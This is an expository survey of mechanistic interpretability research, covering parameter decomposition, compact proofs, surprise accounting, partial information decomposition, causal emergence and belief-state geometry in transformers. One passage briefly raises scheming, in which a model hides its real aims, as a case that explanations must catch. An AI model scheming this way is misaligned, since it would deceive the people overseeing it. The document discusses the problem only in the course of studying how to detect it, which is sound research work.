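VPD rewrites each weight matrix as a sum of *rank-one subcomponents*. Each subcomponent has a "read" direction and a "write" direction. It measures how far the incoming activation vector points along the read direction, and outputs the write direction multiplied by that amount. A matrix may have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. A second network, trained at the same time, estimates on a scale from 0 to 1 how much the model needs each subcomponent at each token.

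Bushnaq and colleagues want the parts of a network to have four properties:

- They add up to the original weights. Any remainder goes into an extra part that the model must always be able to do without.
- The model needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- Any set of parts that includes the needed ones produces the same output.
- Each part contains as little computational machinery as possible.

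The third property is much stricter than the usual ablation test, which removes all the supposedly unneeded parts at once. If two parts cancel each other out, removing both changes nothing, so the usual test would count both as unneeded. But removing only one changes the output, so VPD counts both as needed.

The stricter rule also excludes a trivial solution, which is to invent a separate part for each training example that gives the right output when it is the only one switched on. These parts would reproduce the model's behaviour on those examples perfectly while revealing nothing about how the model works. They fail VPD's test because switching on the other parts as well would make the output wrong.

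Nobody can test every combination of thousands of parts. During training, VPD sets the unneeded parts to random strengths and penalizes any resulting change in the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence. It also runs an *adversarial ablation*, in which an optimizer searches for the strengths that change the predictions most. In both tests, a part the model fully needs stays fully on, while a part it doesn't need at all can take any strength from 0 to 1.

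For the fourth property, VPD penalizes parts that the model needs often. Bushnaq and colleagues support this penalty with an argument from description length, although they say they arrived at the penalty largely by trial and error. If the model uses a part on 1,000 tokens, a rounding error in that part does damage each time, so the part's numbers need more bits of precision. The number of bits grows with the logarithm of the number of uses. One part that the model needs on half of all tokens therefore incurs a slightly larger penalty than two parts that it needs on a quarter each. In related work, *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) proves that the local learning coefficient helps determine the excess length of a certain two-part code.

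### What the decomposition found

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They gave VPD 38,912 subcomponents for the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices. It used about 10,000 of them in total, and an average of 205 at each token.

| Setting of the subcomponents | Loss | Share of original training that reaches the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
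| All on | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded ones at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Unneeded ones off | 2.94 | 12% |

A model that needs only 205 parts per token performs about as well as the original did after 12% of its training. The adversarial results are weaker. After 20 steps of searching for harmful strengths, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83, but after 320 steps it was 40.2. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness is too strict a requirement, because an adversary can line up many small, normally harmless interactions between superposed circuits, but they do not know how much robustness is enough.

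An example from Bushnaq and colleagues shows why some adversarial testing is necessary. Given the text "< u , v", the model assigns a probability of 0.547 to a closing angle bracket. They found 14 subcomponents that were enough to predict the bracket when everything else was switched off. This very short explanation failed completely when an adversary could switch other subcomponents back on.

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with *transcoders*, sparse dictionaries trained to predict an MLP block's output from its input. When they replaced all four MLP blocks, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders did for the same number of active parts, under three ways of counting parts. But VPD is trained to match the model's final output, while transcoders are usually trained to match each layer's output. Some transcoders that were also trained to match the final output did better than VPD.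 One set raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

These transcoders worked well only under the conditions they were trained under. Those trained on inputs that included earlier transcoders' errors raised the loss by 1.6 to 2.2 when given clean inputs. Those trained on clean inputs did even worse when given inputs with errors. VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 across these tests. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had partly learned to compensate for one another's errors instead of imitating the original blocks.

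VPD also avoided feature splitting. It used 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents (counted slightly differently from above) whether it was given half the original number or up to four times as many, while the number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

If a network had a single shortest description and VPD found it, running VPD from different random starting points should give the same parts. But the average cosine similarity between each read or write direction and its best match in another run was only about 0.5, compared with 0.81 for single-layer transcoders trained in the usual way. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions.

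As a practical test, Bushnaq and colleagues edited the model by hand. They chose a subcomponent that was active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and replaced its write direction with one that raises the probability of the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. They compared this edit with LoRA, a standard technique that trains small additions to a weight matrix, applied to the same matrix. With 10 training examples, LoRA disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit did but disturbed text elsewhere more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. Bushnaq and colleagues call the task cherry-picked, because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons, but they knew what to change without training on any examples of the new behaviour.

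### Activations, parameters and computation

Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that VPD minimizes the right description length. An SAE gives a short description of a network's activations, and VPD gives a short description of the parameters that the network uses on an input. Researchers ultimately want a short description of the computation, including the nonlinear steps.

In the two-switch network, for example, the hidden activations take 1.5 bits to state and the parameters take nine numbers, but neither description explains why the output is 0 when both switches are on. To understand why, a reader has to follow the numbers through the nonlinear step and see the second neuron cancel the first.

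In a large network, a few simple parts could still interact in complicated ways. Bushnaq and colleagues can trace which subcomponents influence which others, but nobody could calculate the model's output from those traces alone. They say the field lacks a general measure of how simple a part's computation is, and rank and frequency of use are only stand-ins.

### Proofs and surprises

A mathematical proof about a network has to deal with the network's computation. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how much an explanation can shorten such a proof. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP block, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, and copies what it attends to.

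Gross and colleagues then wrote 102 computer-assisted strategies for proving that a model's accuracy is at least some value. Three of them show the trade-off:

| Proof strategy | Approximate number of calculations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat attention, copying and the direct path separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the attention pattern to combine cases | 2 million | 70.2% |

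For some strategies, models that fitted the explanation more closely also had tighter bounds at the same proof length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to score an explanation's accuracy and simplicity.

The proven accuracy falls because a proof must assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. In the real model, small errors in different matrices mostly don't build up, but a short proof cannot rely on this. Some short proofs could establish an accuracy of only 0.0003%. The problem is likely to get worse in larger networks, which have more places for errors to combine.

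The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the project, proposed an alternative in a companion post, *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. Under this approach, someone explaining a network may assume that its parts are unrelated until a relationship is pointed out. *Surprise accounting* then adds the bits needed to state the explanation to the bits of surprise that remain.

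ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. It looks random but outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of input values.

| What the explanation points out | Bits for the explanation | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
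| Every AND in one half also matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three times in four, so each TRUE carries only 0.415 bits of surprise once the reader knows about the last gate. The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits to state and saves just over 15. Together with the last pattern, it shows that one half of the circuit is the negation of the other, so one of them is always TRUE.

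If an analyst applied MDL to the 256 outputs alone, the best model would be "always TRUE", which is correct but ignores the circuit. In surprise accounting, the analyst takes the circuit as given and tries to explain why it always outputs TRUE. Under this method, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of memorized facts if no other explanation has lower total surprise.

For the number-comparing transformer, ARC's method estimated the accuracy much more closely than the proofs did. But it gives no guarantee, because someone may later point out a relationship that changes the estimate. ARC had planned to search for low-surprise explanations automatically while a network trains. *Low probability estimation* describes a newer idea from ARC, the "matching sampling principle". This is the conjecture that if researchers can estimate something by running a network on random inputs, they can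 estimate it at least as well from the network's structure.

### Wiring, parts and human concepts

Description length could also include the effort of understanding the description. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) represents a network as a diagram of boxes joined by wires and divides the complexity of an explanation into two parts. *Representation complexity* is the number of bits needed to describe the wiring and the contents of the boxes. *Interpretation complexity* is the number of bits needed to translate the boxes into terms that a person understands. The goal is to find the explanation with the lowest total among those that are accurate within a chosen tolerance.

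The *parsimony criterion* compares explanations that divide the same network differently. If the network's function stays the same, a new division is at least as good as the old one when it saves at least as many bits in representation as it adds in interpretation.

Gauderis and colleagues illustrate representation complexity with a classifier that uses 64 input features to score two animals and two colours. They count 8 bits for each parameter and 16 for each box or wire. As a single matrix, the classifier takes 2,096 bits. A version with separate animal and colour boxes that share some inputs takes 1,824. Removing an unnecessary wire between the animal pathway and the colour box fully separates the two tasks and reduces the total to 1,744.

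They do not calculate interpretation complexity for this example or for a real network. They argue that separating the two jobs cannot make the classifier harder to understand, which is reasonable in this case. But when a new division replaces familiar parts with strange ones, someone would have to measure the increase in interpretation complexity before applying the criterion.

### Does the answer depend on the language?

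The main objection to all these proposals is that the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. The SAE comparison above assumed 8 bits per value. At 32 bits, a common precision in computing, the code with 40 active entries takes 1,840 bits and the one with 35 takes 1,820, so the larger dictionary gives the shorter description. In the animal classifier, the single matrix becomes the shortest description if each box or wire requires more than about 75 bits.

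VPD has a similar setting, the number of bits that each unit of rank counts for. Bushnaq and colleagues have to choose it if they want to group subcomponents into larger parts by minimizing description length. Suppose there are 10,000 groups and the model needs two subcomponents equally often. At 1 bit per unit of rank, their formula merges the pair if the model needs the second on at least 13% of the tokens where it needs the first. At 10 bits, the threshold is 60%.

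The standard theoretical reply is that switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translation program. That helps when descriptions are very long, but here the fixed amount could easily exceed the differences in length between the explanations that researchers want to compare.

Ayonrinde and colleagues have a more practical reply. They first decide how much error is acceptable and then round the values as coarsely as that allows, which gave about 5 bits per value on MNIST. The acceptable error therefore determines the precision. Researchers still have to choose that error, but they can debate it in terms of what they need the explanation for.

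Even in a sensible language, a short description can be hard to understand. Gauderis and colleagues reply that researchers can choose a code that gives shorter descriptions to parts they expect people to understand, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. They prove that if a shorter description in this code always means parts that are at least as easy to interpret, then every shortening that preserves the network's function satisfies the parsimony criterion. The result depends heavily on that assumption, and finding a code that meets it requires knowing what people find easy to interpret. The approach rests on a hope they call explanatory optimism, that capable networks mostly rely on regularities people can understand.

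Some evidence supports that hope. Bushnaq and colleagues showed a language model several texts on which a subcomponent mattered and one on which it didn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. After they filtered out weak activity, VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as transcoders trained in the usual way. The test shows that the subcomponents become active on related texts, but not whether anyone understands what they do.

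Short descriptions also tend to leave out rare behaviour, which may be what a safety researcher most wants to find. Stating one dictionary entry of 768 numbers at 8 bits each takes 6,144 bits. If the entry is active once in a million tokens and saves 20 bits each time, it needs about 307 million tokens to save as many bits as it takes to state, so the shortest description of any shorter text omits it.

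The discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises a related problem about scheming, in which a model hides its real aims. An explanation would have to cover the scheming even if including it didn't help account for the model's performance or simplify the explanation. A researcher who had returned to ARC later replied that the organization had much clearer and bolder answers to most such questions in 2026 than in 2025, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

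## Shared and joint information: redundancy, synergy and causal emergence

If two neurons together carry 1 bit about an answer, each might carry the whole bit, or neither might carry anything without the other. Their joint mutual information with the answer is 1 bit in both cases. Some researchers therefore think mutual information explains little until it is split into what the parts share (redundancy), what each part holds alone and what exists only in their combination (synergy). Under a related theory, causal emergence, a coarse description of a system can be more informative about cause and effect than a fully detailed one.

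### Four kinds of information

In 2010 Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed *partial information decomposition* (PID). With two sources, X₁ and X₂, and a target Y, it has four terms: redundancy (R), synergy (S), and the unique information that only one of the sources carries (U₁ and U₂). Three equations tie these terms to ordinary mutual information:

I(X₁;Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂;Y) = R + U₂

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

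If no term can be negative, the equations are enough to settle two simple cases:

| Example | I(X₁;Y) | I(X₂;Y) | I(X₁,X₂;Y) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y records whether exactly one of two switches is on (XOR) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 bit of synergy |
| X₁, X₂ and Y are copies of one fair coin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 bit of redundancy |

The split depends on the choice of parts. Suppose an analyst describes the two switches by the state of the first and by whether they differ. No information is lost, but the second variable now gives the answer by itself, so the bit of synergy becomes a bit of unique information. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021), in *Greater than the parts*, defend this dependence on the grounds that a theory about wholes and parts should give different results for different parts. However, PID therefore gives no basis for choosing the parts.

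A network may also need a component whose information is redundant. In the two-switch network from the first section, h₁ counts the switches that are on, so it carries the full bit about the answer. The other hidden neuron, h₂, carries 0.31 bits, all of it redundant with h₁. Removing h₂ still causes an error, because the output neuron only adds and subtracts, and cannot compute the answer from h₁ alone.

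### One equation too few

Three equations are not enough to determine four unknowns. They fix only the difference between synergy and redundancy, so any increase in one requires an equal increase in the other. Researchers therefore have to define one of the terms separately, and most define redundancy.

Proposed measures of redundancy disagree even in simple cases. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair bits and let Y be the pair of them, so that each source carries 1 bit about Y and together they carry 2. The equations of partial information decomposition then allow equal amounts of redundancy and synergy, anywhere from 0 to 1 bit. Williams and Beer's own definition gives 1 bit of each, because it compares how much each source reveals about Y and not what it reveals. Critics objected that the redundancy should be zero because the bits are independent.

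The objection depends on Y having a first half and a second half. Its four values could just as well be called A, B, C and D. If renaming them should make no difference, it is less obvious that the sources provide different information. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 approaches to PID and find no consensus on which is best.

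More mathematics is unlikely to produce a definition of redundancy and synergy that satisfies everyone. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) proves that three requirements, each extending a standard property of information, cannot all hold: no term is negative, relabelling changes nothing, and the information about a two-part target equals the information about one part plus the further information about the other.

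According to *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (2025), synergies in larger systems can add up to more than the total information in the system. Take two random bits and a third that records whether they differ. The three contain only 2 bits of information, but any two of them determine the remaining one synergistically, which makes three synergies of 1 bit each. The terms therefore cannot always be read as separate parts of one total.

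The number of terms also grows rapidly with the number of sources. Two sources have 4 terms, three have 18, four have 166, five have 7,579 and six have more than 7.8 million. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, consider a full decomposition intractable for six or more sources. Researchers who study larger systems calculate selected terms, decompose small groups and average the results, or measure only the overall balance between synergy and redundancy. Harsanyi dividends, a tool from game theory discussed alongside the Shapley value, also measure joint effects, but in units of output instead of bits.

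### A synergistic core in language models

Neuroscientists have used PID to argue that the human brain has a "synergistic core" in regions associated with complex thought, while regions that handle sensation and movement are more redundant. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, January 2026) reports a similar pattern in language models.

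Models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families received six kinds of prompts, from correcting grammar to writing a comforting dialogue. The length of every attention head's output vector was recorded as each model generated 100 tokens. In DeepSeek V2 Lite, a mixture-of-experts model, the same measurement was made for experts instead of heads.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues then scored every pair of heads with an extension of PID that follows information over time. The sources are the two heads' activity at one token, and the targets are their activity at the next. At each of the two times, information can be redundant, unique to the first head, unique to the second, or synergistic, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 terms. They kept the terms for information that is synergistic at both times and information that is redundant at both times. For each head, they averaged each term over all the pairs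 that include it. They then ranked the heads on both averages and subtracted one rank from the other.

In all the model families, heads in the middle layers ranked as mostly synergistic, and those in the early and late layers as mostly redundant. In Pythia-1B, this pattern was absent at the start of training and appeared gradually, so it is not built into the architecture.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also intervened on the heads:

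| Intervention | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove heads, most synergistic first | Five random orders | Larger change in the model's predictions |
| Add noise to the most synergistic 25% | Redundant heads; random heads | Largest drop on the MATH benchmark; noise in redundant heads did least harm |
| Reinforcement learning on only the most synergistic 50% | Most redundant 50%; random 50% | Highest MATH score |
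| Supervised training on the same heads | Same | No significant difference |

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues ran both training experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, repeating each condition five times. With reinforcement learning, the average score for synergistic heads was about 1.4 standard deviations above that for random heads and 5.0 above that for redundant heads. These gaps are measured relative to the variation between runs, so they don't show how many more problems the model solved. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning needs synergistic heads because it promotes generalization, while supervised training promotes memorization, which can happen anywhere in the network.

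The interventions show that the ranking identifies heads that matter, but not that they matter because of their synergy. Synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, while a random set is spread over all layers, so damaging any middle-layer heads might have had the same effect. Comparing synergistic and redundant heads from the same layer would be a better control.

It is also unclear what the synergy score measures. Suppose two heads never interact, and each head's activity carries 1 bit about its own next value and none about the other's. Predicting the pair's next state is then much like the case of the two independent bits. Riedl and Rosas describe the study as setting redundancy equal to the smaller of the two sources' mutual informations. Applying that rule to all 16 terms gives 2 bits of persistent synergy and no persistent redundancy, with negative values in other terms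 balancing the total. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues instead give Williams and Beer's formula, which has the same difficulty with independent bits. A head could therefore score as synergistic without combining any information, because its activity is predictable and unrelated to that of other heads.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that a vector's length is a crude summary. Two output vectors of the same length can point in different directions and represent different features. Their analysis also leaves out the MLP blocks, which contain a large share of a transformer's parameters.

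### Images, words and reasoning steps

PID is better justified when a problem has two natural sources. Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, used the image and the text of a multiple-choice question as sources and the model's own answer as the target. They estimated what each source contributes alone by replacing the other with noise.

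Across 26 models, those with more synergy between image and text were more accurate on two benchmarks, with correlations of about 0.75. On two other benchmarks, one of them medical, the correlations were 0.36 (not statistically significant) and 0.43. When Xiu and colleagues removed the images, models with more synergy lost more accuracy on the first two benchmarks (correlations of 0.81 and 0.74), as expected if synergy reflects real use of the image. Xiu and colleagues still describe PID as correlational.

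In the models whose intermediate layers could be interpreted, synergy typically rose in the middle-to-late layers, dipped, and then spiked at the last layer. This is compatible with the finding of a core in the middle layers, because the two analyses use different sources and targets. Where synergy appears in a model therefore depends on which sources and targets are chosen.

*Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, October 2026) applies PID to the text of a model's reasoning instead of its activations. The sources are the current step and all the steps before it, and the target is the final answer. A step counts as repetitive if its redundancy with earlier steps exceeds its unique information and its synergy by a chosen factor, 1.25 in the paper's worked examples.

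Because a single solution is not enough to estimate probabilities, Halder and colleagues had another model write up to 50 versions of each problem with different numbers. They then turned the text of each step into a vector and sorted the vectors into 10 clusters. On a benchmark with labelled redundant steps, their method was right 61.9% of the time, compared with 51.6% for a measure of how similar the steps' vectors are and 48.4% for an ordinary measure of information gain. This is a modest success, and there is little data for estimating the probabilities, since three variables with 10 clusters each have 1,000 possible combinations and each problem has at most 50 versions.

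Solutions with more repetitive steps were also longer, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.95 for three models on school-level word problems. Some of this correlation is automatic, because a longer solution has more steps to count. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on the less repetitive solutions shortened its reasoning without much loss of accuracy, though training it on shorter solutions might have done the same.

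### Does emergence require synergy?

AI researchers often call an ability *emergent* if large models have it and small ones do not. Riedl and Rosas want a stricter test that does not depend on scale or on the performance metric. On their account, a system's behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about task-relevant outcomes. They apply this test to attention heads, groups of AI agents and people working with AI.

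One of their practical tests uses a summary variable V, such as a group's total error. It takes the information that V carries about its own next value and subtracts the information that each part carries about it:

Ψ = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(part now; V next)

If V records whether two random bits differ, and keeps its value from one step to the next, neither bit alone predicts its next value, so Ψ is 1 bit. If V is instead the shared value of ten identical bits, Ψ is 1 − 10 = −9 bits. This subtraction can hide synergy in a system that also has a lot of redundancy, so only a positive Ψ is informative.

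Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the scores for language models count synergy only between pairs of heads. Measuring only pairs can miss synergy altogether. For example, if a target records whether an odd number of three switches are on, any two switches carry no information about it, while all three together carry 1 bit. They also accept that the theory does not determine the parts, target, timescale or definition of redundancy, and ask researchers to justify these choices and test alternatives.

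*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) defines emergence differently, reserving the term for cases in which a model succeeds at a task because it has formed new, coarse-grained internal representations. Synergy alone would not meet that standard. A network that computes XOR has one bit of synergy between its inputs, but few people would say it has discovered a new concept.

### When a coarse description scores higher

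Mediano and colleagues use synergy to define *causal emergence*: a summary variable is emergent if it predicts a system's future in ways that the separate parts do not. The term comes from an older theory that Erik Hoel and two colleagues introduced in 2013, which is based on intervention. Its central quantity is *effective information*. An experimenter sets a system to each of its n possible states equally often and measures the mutual information between the state chosen and the state that follows. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, writes it as

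EI = (1/n) Σ D(P(next state | set to s) ‖ P(next state))

where D is the KL divergence, the sum runs over all states s, and P(next state) is the average over all the interventions. Effective information is high when each state leads reliably to a next state that few others lead to.

A four-state system shows how a coarse description can score higher. From A, B or C, the system moves to A, B or C with probability ⅓ each. From D, it stays at D. Merging A, B and C into a single state is a form of coarse-graining, which renormalization also uses. The new description has two states, and each always leads to itself.

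| Description | How often the experimenter sets each state | Effective information | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four states | ¼ each | 0.81 bits | 41% |
| Two states | ½ each | 1 bit | 100% |
| Four states | ⅙ each for A, B and C; ½ for D | 1 bit | 50% |

The top two rows show causal emergence, with a gain of 0.19 bits. Hoel compares causal emergence to an error-correcting code, which sends fewer distinct messages over a noisy line but makes each one reliable. Merging states can also lower effective information. In a network of logic gates described in *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), one way of merging raises it from 1.15 to 1.55 bits, and another lowers it to 0.18 bits.

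The main objection is that the gain comes from the analyst's change of interventions, as the bottom row shows. Setting the two states of the merged description equally often means setting D half the time instead of a quarter of the time. If the experimenter also sets D half the time in the four-state description, that description scores 1 bit too and the advantage disappears.

Hoel argues in defence that each description should have its own interventions. Engineers testing whether a switch controls a light try "on" and "off" equally often, rather than weighting each by the number of atomic arrangements that correspond to it. Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal Emergence Is Widespread Across Measures of Causation*, also examined more than a dozen measures of causation from philosophy, psychology and other fields, and found cases of causal emergence with all of them. They trace this to two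 things the measures share: how reliably a cause produces its effect, and how much the effect depends on that cause.

Critics have also objected to choosing whichever description scores highest, since a high-scoring description may not be faithful to the system. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) notes that later versions of the theory also require the coarse states to predict the detailed ones to a set accuracy.

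### The 2025 revision

Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, accepts that the theory should not depend on equal interventions and replaces effective information with a score based on those two ingredients. In its information-theoretic form, the new score is effective information divided by its maximum, log₂ n. The last column of the table gives this score for the example above. When A, B and C merge, the score rises from 0.41 to 1 with equal interventions, and it still rises, from 0.5 to 1, with matched interventions.

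The objection therefore doesn't refute the revision in this example, but only because the revision measures something else. With matched interventions, both descriptions convey exactly 1 bit. The two-state description scores higher because 1 bit is the most that two states can convey, while four states could convey 2 bits. It is debatable whether the higher score reflects extra causal power or just a more compact description.

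In the new theory, Hoel also merges states step by step and credits each step with any gain in the score, instead of looking for a single best scale as before. In an example with eight states, the score rises from 0.66 to 1 and then stops rising, so merging states beyond that scale adds nothing. Hoel calls a system more complex if its gains are spread over many scales. The method still requires choosing a path through the possible descriptions of a system, and a large system has too many descriptions to check them all.

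Hoel objects to theories of emergence based on mutual information, such as that of Mediano and colleagues, because mutual information changes with the data while causal relationships do not. Mediano and colleagues had already replied to a similar point by explaining that their equations apply to any probability distribution. The results therefore describe causes if the data come from interventions, but only predictions if they come from observation.

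### Effective information in trained networks

In *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory* (2020), Mattsson, Michaud and Hoel measured effective information between the layers of trained networks. They replaced one layer's activations with independent random values, sorted the values into bins, and calculated how much information reached the next layer. Unlike the information bottleneck, this measure does not depend on a dataset, which they consider an advantage for explaining generalization to unseen inputs.

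The networks were tiny. One classified irises from four measurements, and another classified the digits 0 to 4 from images shrunk to 5 × 5 pixels, using two hidden layers of six neurons. In three runs of each, effective information changed most when the loss was falling fastest and stayed roughly flat once the networks began to overfit. When Mattsson and colleagues added unnecessary layers to the digit network, those layers changed little during training.

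Subtracting the information carried by each neuron-to-neuron connection from the total for the layer gives an estimate of its joint effects. The digit network developed more joint effects than the iris network, which fits the idea that harder tasks need more integration. This estimate can be negative, so it is not synergy as PID defines it.

Random activations also include combinations that no real input would produce, so the measurement covers behaviour that may never occur in use. It also does not scale to large layers. With 8 bins per neuron, a layer of six neurons has 262,144 possible states, and Mattsson and colleagues needed about 10 million random samples for a stable estimate. A layer of 12 neurons would have almost 69 billion states. Mattsson and colleagues did not search for coarser descriptions of their networks that would score higher, so the experiment shows that effective information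 changes during training but does not test for causal emergence.

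## Predicting a network's representations from the structure of its data

Researchers who use *computational mechanics* work out what an ideal predictor of the dataset would have to keep track of, and then look for it inside the network. Mattsson, Michaud and Hoel, by contrast, gave their networks random activations so that the results would not depend on any dataset. Computational mechanics describes what a good predictor keeps, as the information bottleneck does, but it also specifies the geometric pattern that the activations should form.

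Physicists have developed the theory since 1989, at first to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. *Generative sequence modeling for infinite memory processes via predictive states* (2026) lists later uses in ecology, chemistry, neuroscience and finance.

### What an ideal predictor tracks

A *hidden Markov model* (HMM) is a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step. An observer sees the tokens but not the states. For example, the Zero-One-Random process emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. It has three hidden states: S₀ emits 0, S₁ emits 1, and Sᵣ emits either with equal probability.

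Someone who knows these rules still has to work out where in the cycle the process is. The observer's probabilities for the three states make up a *belief state*. After each token x, Bayes' rule turns the old belief state η into a new one:

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1)

Here η is a row of probabilities, T⁽ˣ⁾ is a matrix whose entries give the probability of emitting x while moving from one state to another, and 1 is a column of ones. Multiplying by this column adds up the numerator's entries, and dividing by that total makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

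Suppose the observer starts with ⅓ for each state and sees a 1. The process cannot have been in S₀. Either it was in S₁ and has moved to Sᵣ (probability ⅓ × 1), or it was in Sᵣ, happened to emit 1, and has moved to S₀ (⅓ × ½). The numerator is therefore (⅙, 0, ⅓), which sums to ½, and the new belief state is (⅓, 0, ⅔). The same calculation gives the other rows:

| Tokens seen | S₀ | S₁ | Sᵣ | Chance that the next token is 0 |
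|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | ½ |
| 1 | ⅓ | 0 | ⅔ | ⅔ |
| 10 | ½ | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The *mixed-state presentation* of the process is the full set of belief states and the tokens that lead from one to another. Here it has seven belief states, although three hidden states are enough to generate the data, so predicting a process can take more states than generating it.

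The probabilities of three hidden states sum to 1, so they can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. With more states, the triangle becomes a higher-dimensional shape called a simplex. Each process has its own pattern of points, which researchers can calculate before training a network.

### A fractal calculated in advance

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step, the process stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the token that matches its new state with probability 0.85 and each of the other two with probability 0.075.

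No token ever rules out a state, so the observer never becomes certain. After an A, the belief state is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If a B follows, it becomes about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). Longer sequences give more distinct points. Each of the three tokens has its own update rule, which maps the whole pattern onto a smaller, distorted copy of itself. The pattern therefore contains three such copies, which makes it a fractal.

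Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next Mess3 token. It had four layers, one attention head in each, and a residual stream of 64 numbers. They then used ordinary linear regression to find the best map from an activation vector a to the matching belief state b:

b ≈ Wa + c

Plotting the mapped activations from the last layer revealed the fractal. The map has only 195 adjustable parameters, while there are nearly 89,000 sequences of up to 10 tokens, so the regression is very unlikely to have produced the pattern by itself.

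They checked this in several ways. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and the regression error fell along with the loss. A regression fitted to 20% of the data recovered the pattern in the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the sequences, which kept the fractal but broke its connection to the inputs, the regression mapped every activation to the centre of the triangle.

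### Distinctions that the next token does not reveal

Mess3 is a weaker test than it appears, because its belief state can be worked out from the next-token probabilities, which the network has to compute anyway. Finding the fractal in the last layer therefore doesn't show that the network keeps track of anything beyond those probabilities.

A second process emits two random bits, then a third that records whether they differ, and repeats. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities, so it can be used to test which of the two a network represents. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the network's representations of these states. Distances between the true belief states accounted for 95% of the variation, and distances between next-token probabilities accounted for 31%.

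The Zero-One-Random process shows why a predictor needs these extra distinctions. After either 10 or 01, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But if it is 0, the token after that must be 1 when the history was 10 and 0 when it was 01. A predictor that merged the two histories could not determine this second token.

This argument holds strictly for a recurrent network, which carries a single state forward from token to token. Ideal prediction requires that state to hold everything in the past that bears on any part of the future. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so it could in principle recover a distinction it had dropped. Shai and colleagues accept that the implication is much less obvious for transformers, and treat it as a hypothesis. Their second network fits the hypothesis, but not neatly, because they could recover its belief states only from all the layers joined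 together, not from the last layer or any other single layer. The last layer is used only to predict the next token, so the network can drop other distinctions before that layer.

Ideal prediction does not require a linear code either. Rick Goldstein had built a transformer by hand that predicts the same process perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. The evidence that trained networks do represent them linearly is experimental, and the 2024 experiments did not establish whether the networks use these representations to update the belief states.

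### How attention approximates the update

Bayesian updating works one step at a time, with each belief built on the last. An attention head handles all the earlier tokens at once and adds up their contributions. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out the update that a head could manage under this restriction:

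P(state) + Σ [P(state | one earlier token) − P(state)]

The head starts from the overall probability of a state and adds a correction for each token, ignoring the other tokens. If Mess3 has a 0.15 probability of moving to each other state and a 0.6 probability of emitting the matching token, the exact belief in the first state after a long run of A's is about 82%. The head's sum gives 93%, because it adds a correction for every A without accounting for how likely the earlier A's had already made that state.

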